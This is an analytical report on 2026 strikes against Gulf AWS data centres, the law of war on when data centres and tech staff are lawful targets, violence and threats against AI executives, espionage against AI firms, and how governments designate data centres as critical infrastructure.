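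AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones that have separate power, cooling and network links, so that the region can keep working if one zone fails. *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the strikes took down two of the UAE region's three zones, more than the region was designed to withstand. The Bahrain region lost one zone to a power failure. Customers lost access to basic services such as virtual servers, file storage and databases. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank reported disruption, as did the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem and two payment firms.

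*Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) contrasts the local effects of the strikes with earlier AWS software failures that disrupted services around the world. But engineers can often fix a software fault within a day, whereas the drones damaged buildings and power supplies, and putting out the fires caused water damage as well.

### Later strikes and Iran's threats

In late March Amazon confirmed that the fighting had disrupted its Bahrain region, and a spokesperson blamed drone activity (*AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict*). Iran struck Bahrain again on April 1. According to *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (Pattanaik, 2026), the country's interior ministry reported a fire at an unnamed company's facility, and a person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it was Amazon's. The loss of a second zone that month took the whole Bahrain region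 offline. Iranian state media also claimed a strike on an Oracle data centre in Dubai on April 2 (Georgia Tech, 2026), but this is weak evidence because Iran was a party to the war.

Fighting resumed after a June agreement between the United States and Iran. On July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody could independently verify this at the time, according to Altawell's *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). Newsit's *Φρουροί της Επανάστασης* (2026) reported a similar claim a few days later. In August, Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported that satellite images showed extensive damage at an Amazon facility in Bahrain, but it is unclear how much of it dated from July.

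Iran's data centres also came under attack. On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit one in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah, which pays much of Iran's military. SMEX, a digital rights group, cited civil society reports that American and Israeli forces had struck at least two data centres in the city.

That same day Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guards, published a list of regional sites that it called "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept (2026). On March 31 the Guards issued a broader threat, reported in IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026). They named 18 companies and accused American technology and AI firms of helping to choose and track people for assassination. The Guards said they would hit one company facility for every further assassination in Iran, starting at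 8 p.m. Tehran time on April 1. They told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces at once and people living within a kilometre to evacuate.

The list included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, but also Boeing, Tesla and JP Morgan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon were not on it, yet the next reported strike hit Amazon. The statement did not name any sites or say where the attacks would take place, but Aaj News' *Iran to target US tech firms if more leaders killed* quotes it as addressing residents "in all countries of the region", which suggests that the Guards meant the Middle East. An employee in Dubai or Riyadh could not tell from the warning which buildings were dangerous.

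### What the attacks achieved

The clearest effect was lasting damage to cloud services. Amazon reported progress on repairs within three days, but the UAE sites were still disrupted on March 11. In an internal memo in April, Amazon reportedly described its UAE and Bahrain regions as "hard down" and told teams to focus on moving customers elsewhere, according to Republic World's *Amazon Confirms Damage to AWS Centres in Dubai, Bahrain* (2026). Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* reported that 37 services in the UAE were still disrupted on April 30. Amazon waived March charges worth an estimated $150 million and then stopped billing customers in the affected regions, according to *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers* (2026).

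On September 15 Amazon said it could not recover data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, so the Bahrain region will probably be offline for at least nine months. That is much longer than the three months for major repairs in the earlier Anthropic example, although engineers there did not work under the threat of another strike.

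Replacing the failed zones took a very long time, but customers reduced the harm by moving much of their work to other regions. Amazon had urged them to leave Bahrain after the first zone failed in March, and most did so before the second failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A large AI training run would be harder to move.

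Iran has had less success driving technology companies out of the Gulf. In October its parliamentary speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone in the region who helped AI or data companies that aided attacks on Iran. But work on more than $100 billion of AI projects had generally continued, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), and in September Microsoft added $2 billion to its Gulf commitments. The effect on later projects may be greater. Tahir Gok, a data centre consultant, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about new investment there. The UAE is considering spreading a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus across the country, partly because of the attacks.

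### Whether the sites served a military purpose

Amazon has confirmed the damage but has not said whether any military used the sites. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reported that the company did not directly answer when asked whether the sites hosted American government or military workloads, or whether the strikes had injured anyone.

Iran has given several reasons for the attacks. In March the Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there, while Iran's Fars News Agency said the aim was to "identify" the role of such centres. In July the Guards said the Bahrain facility helped gather intelligence for the US military. Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026) reported that Iranian media also presented the July strike as retaliation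 for an American attack on a nuclear power project. Iran does not appear to have published evidence for its claims about military use.

No public evidence connects the damaged data centres to military targeting, though some analysts have inferred a military role for them from what AWS does elsewhere. Responsible Statecraft said that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data. Its reasoning was that the US military reportedly used Claude in the war and Claude runs on AWS. But AWS has data centres in 39 regions, so any such processing could have happened outside the Gulf.

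Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, by the legal scholars Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt, gives reasons to doubt the connection. American rules require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official approves an exception. If the United States used the Gulf sites, it was more likely to run AI close to the fighting, where short delays matter, than to store secrets. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told DefenseScoop that Amazon keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, but that less sensitive data from military contractors might have been at the damaged sites.

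The data centres may also have served the Gulf states' own forces. Amazon's publicity material suggests that Bahrain had moved about 85% of its government data to the local AWS region. Iran's attacks put it in an armed conflict with Bahrain and the UAE as well, so military work for either country could have made a site a lawful target. It is not publicly known whether the sites did any such work.

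The Gulf strikes had no publicly known effect on military operations. The best-documented military effect of any data centre attack in this war was on the Iranian side. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* says that the strike on Bank Sepah disrupted soldiers' pay. The cause is uncertain, however, because The Jerusalem Post reported that an apparent cyberattack had disrupted the bank's services the day before.

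Iran may not have been seeking a military effect. Gorman thought Iran mainly wanted to exert political and economic pressure. The Georgia Tech essay, by a doctoral student in international security, suggests that the data centres may simply have been easy to hit. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles at the UAE and Bahrain, and some of the few that got through struck hotels and airports.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

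The law of war protects civilian objects, meaning everything that is not a military objective. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets a two-part test. An object is a military objective only if it meets both conditions:

1. Its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action.
2. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in whole or in part, offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

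Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the treaty, but they accept this definition as customary law, which binds all states. The definition applies to both sides in a war, whoever started it.

For a data centre, the important factors are its current use and its "purpose", which here means its intended future use. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that the answer depends on what a particular facility is doing at the time. The table applies the test to typical cases.

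| What the data centre is doing | Probable status |
|---|---|
| Running a model that helps an army choose targets | Military objective |
| Storing military intelligence that the army has also copied elsewhere | Usually a military objective, though destroying it brings less advantage |
| Fine-tuning a model that an army is using in the war | Possibly a military objective |
| Serving only civilians now, after training a model that an army later adopted | Civilian |
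| Storing personnel files on officials with no military role | Civilian |
| Serving only civilians, for a company with military contracts elsewhere | Civilian |

The Guards' threat of March 31 does not meet this test, because they singled out companies rather than buildings in military use. Retaliation for an assassination is not a military advantage either. An attacker must also establish a target's status before striking, so Iran could not lawfully bomb a data centre to find out what was in it. The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt must presume an object is civilian.

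Klonowska and Schmitt concluded that the March 1 strikes were unlawful if the sites had no current or planned military use, but that public information was not enough for a definitive judgment. The July strike is even harder to justify, since Amazon's Bahrain region had been offline for months. Attacking idle servers offers little military advantage unless the enemy is about to use them or has other equipment in the building.

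#### Buildings that serve an army and civilians

Suppose one of a data centre's ten halls runs targeting software for an air force and the other nine serve banks and a hospital. Under the dominant view, the military use makes the whole building a military objective, but an attack on it may still be unlawful.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians and civilian objects to be excessive compared with the direct military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether damage to the nine civilian halls counts. The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single military objective and do not weigh the loss of its civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and many lawyers would count the civilian servers. On either view, the attacker must consider injuries to people inside and nearby, and foreseeable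 deaths at the hospital if its systems fail.

Much of the harm that Gulf residents experienced would carry little legal weight. Losing access to a bank account or a delivery app is legally an inconvenience unless it leads to physical harm, such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether data counts as an object, so permanently losing customers' files may not count as damage to civilian property. The losses can be very large even without a war. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) cites a 2021 fire at a French data centre that took down more than 3.6 million web pages.

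Good backups can also give a data centre some legal protection, at least against an attacker that follows the law. If the air force could switch to another site within minutes, destroying this one would bring little advantage, so the same civilian harm would be more likely to be excessive.

The attacker must also take feasible precautions. If it could cut off the air force with a cyberattack, or destroy only the military hall, the ICRC's approach would require it to do so. But the attacker may struggle to tell which hall is military, because cloud companies hide such details for security. Castellanos-Jankiewicz noted that the companies themselves do not always know what a customer is running.

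Defending governments also have a duty to keep military work away from civilian systems where feasible. They could use separate buildings, or at least avoid data centres that also support hospitals and banks. When North Korea attacked South Korea's military data centre in 2017, civilian services were unaffected because the military had its own facility. Israel, however, has argued that commercial clouds give its forces capabilities that state-owned data centres could not provide.

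#### How close the military connection must be

The US Defense Department's manual on the law of war says that an object's contribution to military action need not be direct or proximate, but a study group of the International Law Association requires a close connection between the object and the fighting. The United States also accepts attacks on some objects that sustain an enemy's ability to fight, such as oil exports that pay for a war. The ICRC and many lawyers reject this view.

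The strike on Bank Sepah shows why the difference matters. A computer that pays soldiers helps sustain an army but does not take part in its operations, so the strike would be easier to defend under the American view. An enemy that adopted that view could make a similar argument for striking an American cloud company that handles military payrolls or supplies.

### When company staff lose protection

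Employees of AI and cloud companies are civilians, even when their employer works for an army. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, they lose protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. ICRC guidance from 2009 sets three conditions for direct participation. The person's act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction. It must cause that harm directly, or be an integral part of a specific operation that does. It must be designed to support one side at the other's expense, judged by the act's objective purpose and not the person's state of mind.

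A technician who repairs the cooling at a data centre would not meet these conditions, even if an army's software runs there. A researcher who trained a general-purpose model before the war usually would not either. An engineer who helps a military unit use a model to select targets for that night's strike probably would. The hardest cases fall in between, such as an engineer who adjusts a model every day based on the results of the previous day's attacks.

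The Defense Department's manual defines direct participation more broadly, to include acts that effectively and substantially contribute to an enemy's ability to conduct or sustain combat operations. But it excludes work in a distant munitions factory, and ordinary AI development seems closer to that. The ICRC's guidance usually protects weapons scientists too, but it records doubts about extreme cases in which one person's expertise might decide a war, such as that of nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War. An enemy that thought a few AI researchers were equally decisive could argue that they had also lost protection, though scarce expertise alone would not meet the three conditions for direct participation.

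Lawyers also disagree about when civilians who take part in hostilities regain their protection from attack. The ICRC says they regain it after each act of participation, while the United States argues that people who take part repeatedly should not be protected between acts. An engineer who supports strikes by day and goes home at night would be in much greater danger under the American view.

For most staff, the greater risk is being inside a lawful target. They remain civilians there, even if they stay after a warning to leave like the one on March 31. An attacker must count their expected deaths when judging proportionality, but the attack may still be lawful. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* reports that Ukrainian drones killed eight employees in July at two Russian warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries, and describes the warehouses as civilian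 facilities with no apparent connection to the war.

#### Detachment 201

Some technology executives have a different legal position because they hold military commissions. In June 2025 the US Army created Detachment 201, a unit of part-time advisers, and made four of them lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
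- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was then advising Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company

In a war, an enemy may lawfully attack members of the armed forces on active duty at almost any time, whatever they are doing. This applies to an officer who advises on recruitment or software as much as to one who commands a battalion. According to the ICRC's guidance, a reservist who has left active duty and returned to civilian life is a civilian again. The members of Detachment 201 should therefore be protected from attack while doing their company jobs.

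The distinction is less clear in practice for people who often move between the two roles and may discuss similar technology in both. An enemy might not know, or might claim not to know, which role an executive was in on a given day. If there was doubt, the law would require the enemy to presume that the executive was a civilian.

A commission applies only to the person who holds it. An OpenAI executive joining the reserve did not make the company's offices military objectives, and the executive's colleagues remained civilians. When the Guards named Palantir and Meta on March 31, they cited the companies' alleged role in targeting, not these commissions.

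### Whether designation changes a site's legal status

Designating a data centre as critical infrastructure under domestic law would not change its status in war. Designated or not, it would remain protected if it served only civilians and could be attacked if it ran an army's targeting software. A separate Just Security essay on enemy logistics applies the same definition of a military objective to critical infrastructure. Additional Protocol I gives extra protection to a few kinds of facility, including dams and nuclear power stations, but not to data centres.

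The label might still serve as evidence. If a government said it had designated a site because the military depended on it, an enemy could cite this to show that the site made an effective contribution to military action. If the stated reason was that hospitals and banks depended on the site, the designation might instead make the civilian harm from an attack easier to foresee. Governments that want to make that harm clear should explain which civilian services a site supports and avoid describing every AI facility as a military asset.

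Designating data centres as critical infrastructure may matter more in peacetime than in war. In 2015 UN member states endorsed a voluntary norm against cyber operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, and each state decides which infrastructure counts as critical. Designation could therefore strengthen a state's diplomatic complaint about a cyberattack on a data centre.

### What the strikes suggest about attacks on home territory

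The same legal test would apply to data centres in the United States. Ioannis Kalpouzos, an international lawyer visiting Harvard, told The Intercept that a data centre used only or mainly for military work is a lawful target, including those that support the Pentagon's main commercial cloud contract. Some American cloud regions serve only the Defense Department, while others mix military and civilian work. Moving more military AI into ordinary data centres could therefore make more of them lawful targets and endanger the people who live nearby.

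It is much less certain that an enemy could reach data centres on the American mainland. The UAE and Bahrain are just across the Gulf from Iran, within range of cheap drones that could not fly from Iran to the United States. An attacker would need long-range missiles, a launch point closer to the target, or people already in the country. The Gulf strikes are not evidence that Iran has any of these or could use them successfully.

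The strikes are also weak evidence of what a state would dare to do. Iran was already under attack when it struck, and its targets were in smaller countries without nuclear weapons. Ukraine's drone attacks near Moscow show that nuclear weapons do not always protect a country's commercial sites from attack, but Russia and Ukraine had been at war for years. Neither case suggests that a state at peace would bomb a rival's data centre to slow its AI research, a possibility that MAIM depends on.

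Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Bisnow that hitting certain American data centres could disrupt much of the economy, and military operations too if the sites supported them. The United States has far more alternative sites than Bahrain, which had a single AWS region, so a few successful strikes would be less likely to cut off the whole country. They could still destroy data stored in only one place.

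## Violence, threats and spying aimed at AI staff and executives

Three shootings or firebombings within a week in April 2026 drew public attention to the danger to people. Two took place at the same house, and the legal status of the three cases differs widely.

Just before 1 a.m. on April 6, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Indianapolis city councillor Ron Gibson's home while he was asleep inside with his eight-year-old son. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre that Gibson publicly supported. Police called the shooting targeted and the FBI joined the investigation, but Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reported no known arrest as of October 24.

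Prosecutors say that at about 4 a.m. on April 10, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and set an outer gate on fire. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he is also accused of hitting the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair less than an hour later and telling guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him and found kerosene, incendiary devices and a document threatening AI executives. Nobody was hurt at either place.

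California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard, which carry sentences of 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors added explosives and firearms charges. He pleaded not guilty in the state case in May, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that in July the judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19 to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. In late October, Exame still described him as accused and said he had pleaded not guilty to both the state and federal charges.

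The main dispute over the attack at Sam Altman's home is about the suspect's intent. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis and called the case a "property crime, at best" (Associated Press, *Attorney for suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*, 2026). District Attorney Brooke Jenkins responded that it was a targeted attack and that her office would act the same for any San Franciscan. Officials had not said whether Altman was home at the time.

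The third incident may not have been an attack on Altman. Early on April 12, a passenger in a passing car fired a single round near his house, according to SFist's *Two Arrested In Shooting Near Sam Altman’s Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026). Police arrested two people and seized three guns, but booked the pair on suspicion of negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether they had deliberately targeted the home. It is also unclear whether prosecutors charged them.

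### Whether anyone is organising the violence

The most careful attempt to answer this is *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It examines the record of anti-AI violence so far, how new terrorist causes emerge, and what that history suggests about AI. According to Exame's account, the study defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and want to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. It counts two cases, the Indianapolis shooting and the firebomb. It found no link between the attackers, no organisation directing them and no sign of independent attackers inspiring one another.

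Only one of the two cases involved an AI company, and both depend on facts that no court has settled. Nobody knows who shot at Gibson's door. If a jury accepted Ward's account, the attacker would not have meant to kill, and the firebomb attack would no longer meet the definition.

Two cases are also too few to show a trend. If such attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, two in roughly the first ten months of 2026 would be statistically consistent with a long-run average anywhere from one every three years to nine a year.

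The timing of Moreno-Gama's trip also supports the finding that the attacks were unconnected. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, says he first checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6, the day of the Indianapolis shooting, so he had probably planned the trip before he could have heard about the shooting. The best reason for doubt, from the same article, is that police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned the hotel to request a late checkout for him, and thought she might have been helping him. That call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and CSIS still reported no organisation four months later.

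PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, said Moreno-Gama had joined its online forum about two years earlier and posted some 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, although the group had flagged one as ambiguous. He had no role in PauseAI. Both PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group that warns about AI, condemned the attack. No public evidence suggests that either group encouraged him.

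The local US attorney, Craig Missakian, promised to treat the firebomb as "an act of domestic terrorism". But the federal charges listed by the Associated Press are for explosives and an unregistered firearm, and American law has no general crime of domestic terrorism. His use of the term shows how seriously officials took the case, but it isn't evidence of whether anyone else was involved.

CSIS also looked at activity that did not meet its definition. By early September 2026 vandals had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's licence plate cameras, which use AI. White supremacists in Michigan and Texas had begun to combine opposition to data centres with antisemitic messages. Both cases suggest that anger about AI can merge with older causes, such as hostility to surveillance, though destroying a camera is much less serious than trying to kill someone.

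#### What could change the assessment

The main concern in the study is that some opponents will decide peaceful methods can't work. The study uses the African National Congress in South Africa as a historical example. After police fired on protesters at Sharpeville in 1960 and the government banned the party, some members concluded that peaceful politics had become impossible, and in 1961 they formed an armed wing that sabotaged government targets and infrastructure. Extreme online communities could add to the danger by rewarding violence with approval, and one attack could give the next attacker a method and a target.

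Some earlier movements against new technology mostly avoided attacking people. The Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, mostly broke machines, and the Cold War movement against nuclear technology was largely peaceful. CSIS notes that parties and civic groups have taken up concerns about AI, which gives opponents an alternative to violence. Voters passed dozens of local restrictions on data centres in November, after the CSIS study came out, which is good evidence that this alternative is available. It offers less to someone who believes AI will soon kill everyone, because a zoning vote in one county does little to prevent that.

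CSIS would revise its view if it saw coordination, copied methods, open support for violence in extremist communities, or a spreading belief that protests and elections are useless. It wants the authorities to watch for these signs and protect vulnerable people and sites, without treating peaceful opposition as a step towards violence. Monitoring of lawful activists has already shown how hard it is to keep the two separate.

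### Threats against company staff

Attacks are rare, but threats are more common. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, published in July 2026, used San Francisco police records to describe several threats involving Anthropic:

- On April 15 a man followed an employee through the entrance and showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it. He said the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The incident ended without violence or an arrest.
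- The same month a man who had applied for a job under a false name allegedly threatened to skin employees' children, as punishment for what he said was the theft of his work. Police classed this as a terroristic threat but arrested nobody. The man said he had no real desire to hurt anyone.
- In June a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund, and could not reach a human being, wrote that he would come to the office with his pistol.

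None of these cases looks much like a political campaign. The first man presented himself as giving a warning, another had a grievance about his work, and a third had a grievance about billing. Companies with very large numbers of users will attract some people who are angry or unwell, whatever the public thinks of AI. In 2025, before the attack on Altman's home, Anthropic reported to police that a user had talked about a rifle. Guards have to take all of these cases seriously, but they call for different responses. For example, a working refund line might have prevented the June threat.

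The only published measure of the trend comes from Liferaft, the online surveillance company, which told the Journal that digital threats against AI chiefs and data centres grew sevenfold between late February and May, then fell somewhat in June. The figure is hard to use without a starting number, since it could mean a rise from 10 threats to 70 or from 1,000 to 7,000. Some of the hostile posts may also have been about the Iran war, whose first months fell in the same period. Liferaft sells monitoring to large companies, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a rise. An increase is believable, because police records and security contractors' accounts also indicate a worsening problem, but its size is not well established.

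Threats against public officials are better documented. The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, investigated 14,938 concerning statements, communications and acts aimed at members, their families and staff in 2025, up from 9,474 in 2024. Nobody publishes a comparable count for AI companies, so we can't tell whether an AI executive faces more danger than a member of Congress. The San Francisco records contain only a handful of cases, but they cover one city and only the threats that companies chose to report.

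### Spying and recruitment

Spies usually want staff to stay alive, employed and unsuspected. The best-documented case is Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. According to the Justice Department, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres to a personal cloud account in 2022 and 2023, while secretly working with two technology companies in China.

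Ding, an employee with ordinary access, copied documents over about a year, apparently for a mixture of money and ambition. Nobody appears to have threatened him or broken into anything. The documents concerned computing infrastructure, not model weights, so controls on the weights alone would not have stopped him. The case supports closer monitoring of how staff handle technical documents. It is little help in estimating how many others have done the same, because prosecutors only see those who get caught.

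The accusation that an OpenAI engineer hid a recorder in a conference room is still unproven. If it is true, limits on copying files would not have helped, because a recorder captures conversations.

Reports of foreign agents approaching AI staff are harder to assess, because targets may not recognise an approach and have little reason to publicise one. Such approaches are common in general. In 2023 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, estimated that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. The estimate covers people in every field and does not include how many agreed to help.

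Another method is to get an agent hired. In June 2025 the Justice Department said North Korean workers had used stolen or false identities to get remote jobs at more than 100 American companies. Most wanted the wages, but one gained access to files at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The man who threatened Anthropic's staff had also applied under a false name, apparently for personal reasons. Checking applicants' identities is cheap and far less intrusive than a government clearance.

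#### China's limits on travel

China treats its own AI specialists as both a source of leaks and possible hostages. Early in 2025 American newspapers reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal Chinese companies' progress, or that the United States might detain an executive to use in negotiations, as they believed it had in 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at American request. This was advice, not a formal ban, and people who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and their meetings afterwards. In March 2025 The Information, a technology publication, reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports.

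Limits on foreign travel probably give foreign intelligence services fewer chances to meet researchers in person, but they do nothing about approaches online or at home. They also keep researchers from conferences where they would learn from competitors, and give talented people a reason to leave before the rules reach them. An American government could ask cleared staff to report foreign trips, as it already does, but holding the passports of private employees accused of nothing would be very hard to defend in court. It would also discourage the foreign recruits that some companies depend on.

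### What companies do for their people

Anthropic has had round-the-clock security since 2024, and a spokesman told the Journal that it regularly tells employees about new threats. Its guards are told to calm people down rather than detain them, as they did with the man with the envelope. One security employee wrote online that the job began in 2025 with protecting the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and soon grew to include the founders, other senior executives and their families around the world.

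Some technology leaders now travel with armed guards. A Silicon Valley security firm said its clients usually ask for guards who do not stand out. Some executives avoid talking about AI in public. Ordinary employees get much less protection. Nabih Numair, who has long worked in Silicon Valley security, said AI companies increasingly discourage staff from wearing company logos, especially in unfamiliar areas. This costs nothing and makes strangers less likely to identify an employee by chance, but it would not stop anyone who already knew where the employee lived. Police say the document they found on Moreno-Gama listed names and addresses.

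Figures on spending cover only companies that disclose it. In 2025, 38.1% of technology companies in the S&P 500 share index reported paying for executive protection, up from 26.8% in 2021, according to the data firm Equilar. The Journal picked out three with large increases:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $3 million | $5.6 million |
| Salesforce | About $3 million | About $4 million |
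| Palantir | About $1.2 million | Nearly $3 million |

Oracle's spending went mostly on security at the home of its co-founder, Larry Ellison. These sums are small for such companies, and all date from before the attacks of April 2026. Part of the increase may be a response to the killing of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, in New York in December 2024, which alarmed boards across industries. The figures exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose staff appear in the San Francisco police records, because neither was in the index.

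Labour disputes can disrupt private protection. In August 2026 Anthropic told employees to work from home because its contracted security guards might strike, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. TechRadar had seen no sign of a strike at the time. Working from home is a sensible precaution for office staff, but it does not suit data centre technicians, who have to be on site, or an executive whose home is the target.

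### Whether states should protect private executives

Police can already investigate threats against any resident, warn the target and arrest people who break the law, and prosecutors brought serious charges within days of the attack on Altman's home. Whether the state should also supply bodyguards is a separate question. Neither American constitutional law nor European human rights law makes the right to protection depend on a person's importance. American courts have generally held that the Constitution gives nobody a right to police protection from private violence. European human rights law is more demanding. Since *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), authorities that know of a real and immediate risk to a particular person's life must take reasonable steps to prevent it.

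Governments assign guards to presidents, judges and some legislators because violence against them is a way of overriding elections and courts. That reasoning applies to Gibson, whose attacker apparently wanted to punish or change a decision about land use, but not to Altman, who holds no public office. A city councillor also has far less money for private guards than the head of an AI company. If a government has a limited budget for protecting people from anti-AI violence, local officials who vote on data centres have a stronger claim to it than AI executives.

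Advocates of defence-grade security argue instead that national security depends on what a few people know or decide. RAND's highest security level includes personal protection for executives and key staff for this reason. The argument is stronger for a researcher with rare knowledge or access to model weights than for a chief executive, whom a board can replace. But the most likely danger to that researcher is an approach from a foreign agent, such as a friendly message or a job offer, and a bodyguard is little help against that. Counterintelligence advice and a safe way to report the approach would help more.

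The case for government guards is strongest when the threat comes from another state, because private guards lack the intelligence sources to detect such a plot. CNN reported in 2024 that German security services had protected Armin Papperger, head of the arms maker Rheinmetall, which supplies Ukraine, after American intelligence discovered a Russian plan to kill him and warned Germany. Britain guarded the novelist Salman Rushdie, who ran nothing of strategic value, for years after Iran's leader called for his death in 1989. Both governments acted because a foreign power had singled out a resident, and the same reason would apply to an AI engineer as well as an executive. Iran's wartime threats named companies and told their staff in the region to leave, but no published report describes a foreign state plotting to kill an AI executive in the United States.

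Critics of state protection have a fair point about equal treatment. Ward accused prosecutors of inflating the charges to please a billionaire, and a permanent police detail for Altman would make that suspicion much more common. It would also put officers in daily contact with an executive whose company the government may be regulating or, as with Anthropic, fighting in court. Protecting executives this way would also take many officers, because keeping one guard on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time officers before allowing for holidays and sickness. A two-person detail for each of 50 executives would need at least 420 officers.

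These difficulties favour protecting people according to the threat they face rather than the job they hold. Police would assess any specific, credible danger to an AI worker's life as they would for anyone else, and guards would be a temporary measure for the gravest cases, chiefly those involving a foreign state. On the public evidence, very few people in the industry would qualify today. This rule would also cover people left off a list of important executives, such as a junior engineer whose relatives abroad are under pressure from a government that wants access to a model.

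## What designation has changed where it has been tried

Britain, the European Union and Australia already include data centres in their critical infrastructure rules. The United States does not, but its designation of election infrastructure in January 2017 is a useful precedent for a new AI sector. In each case the government also spent money or passed other laws at about the same time, so the effect of designation is hard to isolate.

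| Case | Who is covered | Duties | Who enforces them | Physical security and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Data centres; the pending bill applies from 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 if the site serves only its owner | None from designation; the bill adds security measures and incident reports | Ofcom, the communications regulator, with the science secretary | The bill's definition includes site security systems; the government's outline has no staff vetting rule |
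| European Union | Medium-sized and large data centre and cloud providers | Risk management and incident reports, starting within 24 hours | National authorities | Both, including background checks for some jobs |
| Australia | Firms that store or process data for governments, or important data for other critical infrastructure | A written risk programme, annual reports, and incident reports within 12 or 72 hours | Department of Home Affairs | Both |
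| US elections | Polling places, voting machines, voter databases and related systems | None | Nobody | Free site assessments; no vetting rule |

These systems would differ in how they treat a site that a developer owned and used only to train its own models. The British bill would cover it, since any large AI site far exceeds the 10-megawatt threshold. The EU rules exclude data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes. The Australian definition depends on handling data for certain customers, so a site used only for training would probably fall outside it. The difference matters less while most developers rent their compute, because the British and EU rules apply to the companies they rent from.

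None of the four systems singles out frontier developers. The EU deals with model weights in a separate law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and their physical infrastructure.

### Britain

British ministers promised data centres practical help when they designated them as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. If hackers attacked a data centre holding important health service data, for example, the government would step in to limit disruption to appointments and operations, according to Electrical Review's *Data centres join power grid in gaining Critical National Infrastructure designation* (2024). Capacity Media's *Data centres gain protected status in UK as ‘Critical National Infrastructure’* reported that a new government team would monitor threats to the sites. Ministers also hoped the status would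 attract investors.

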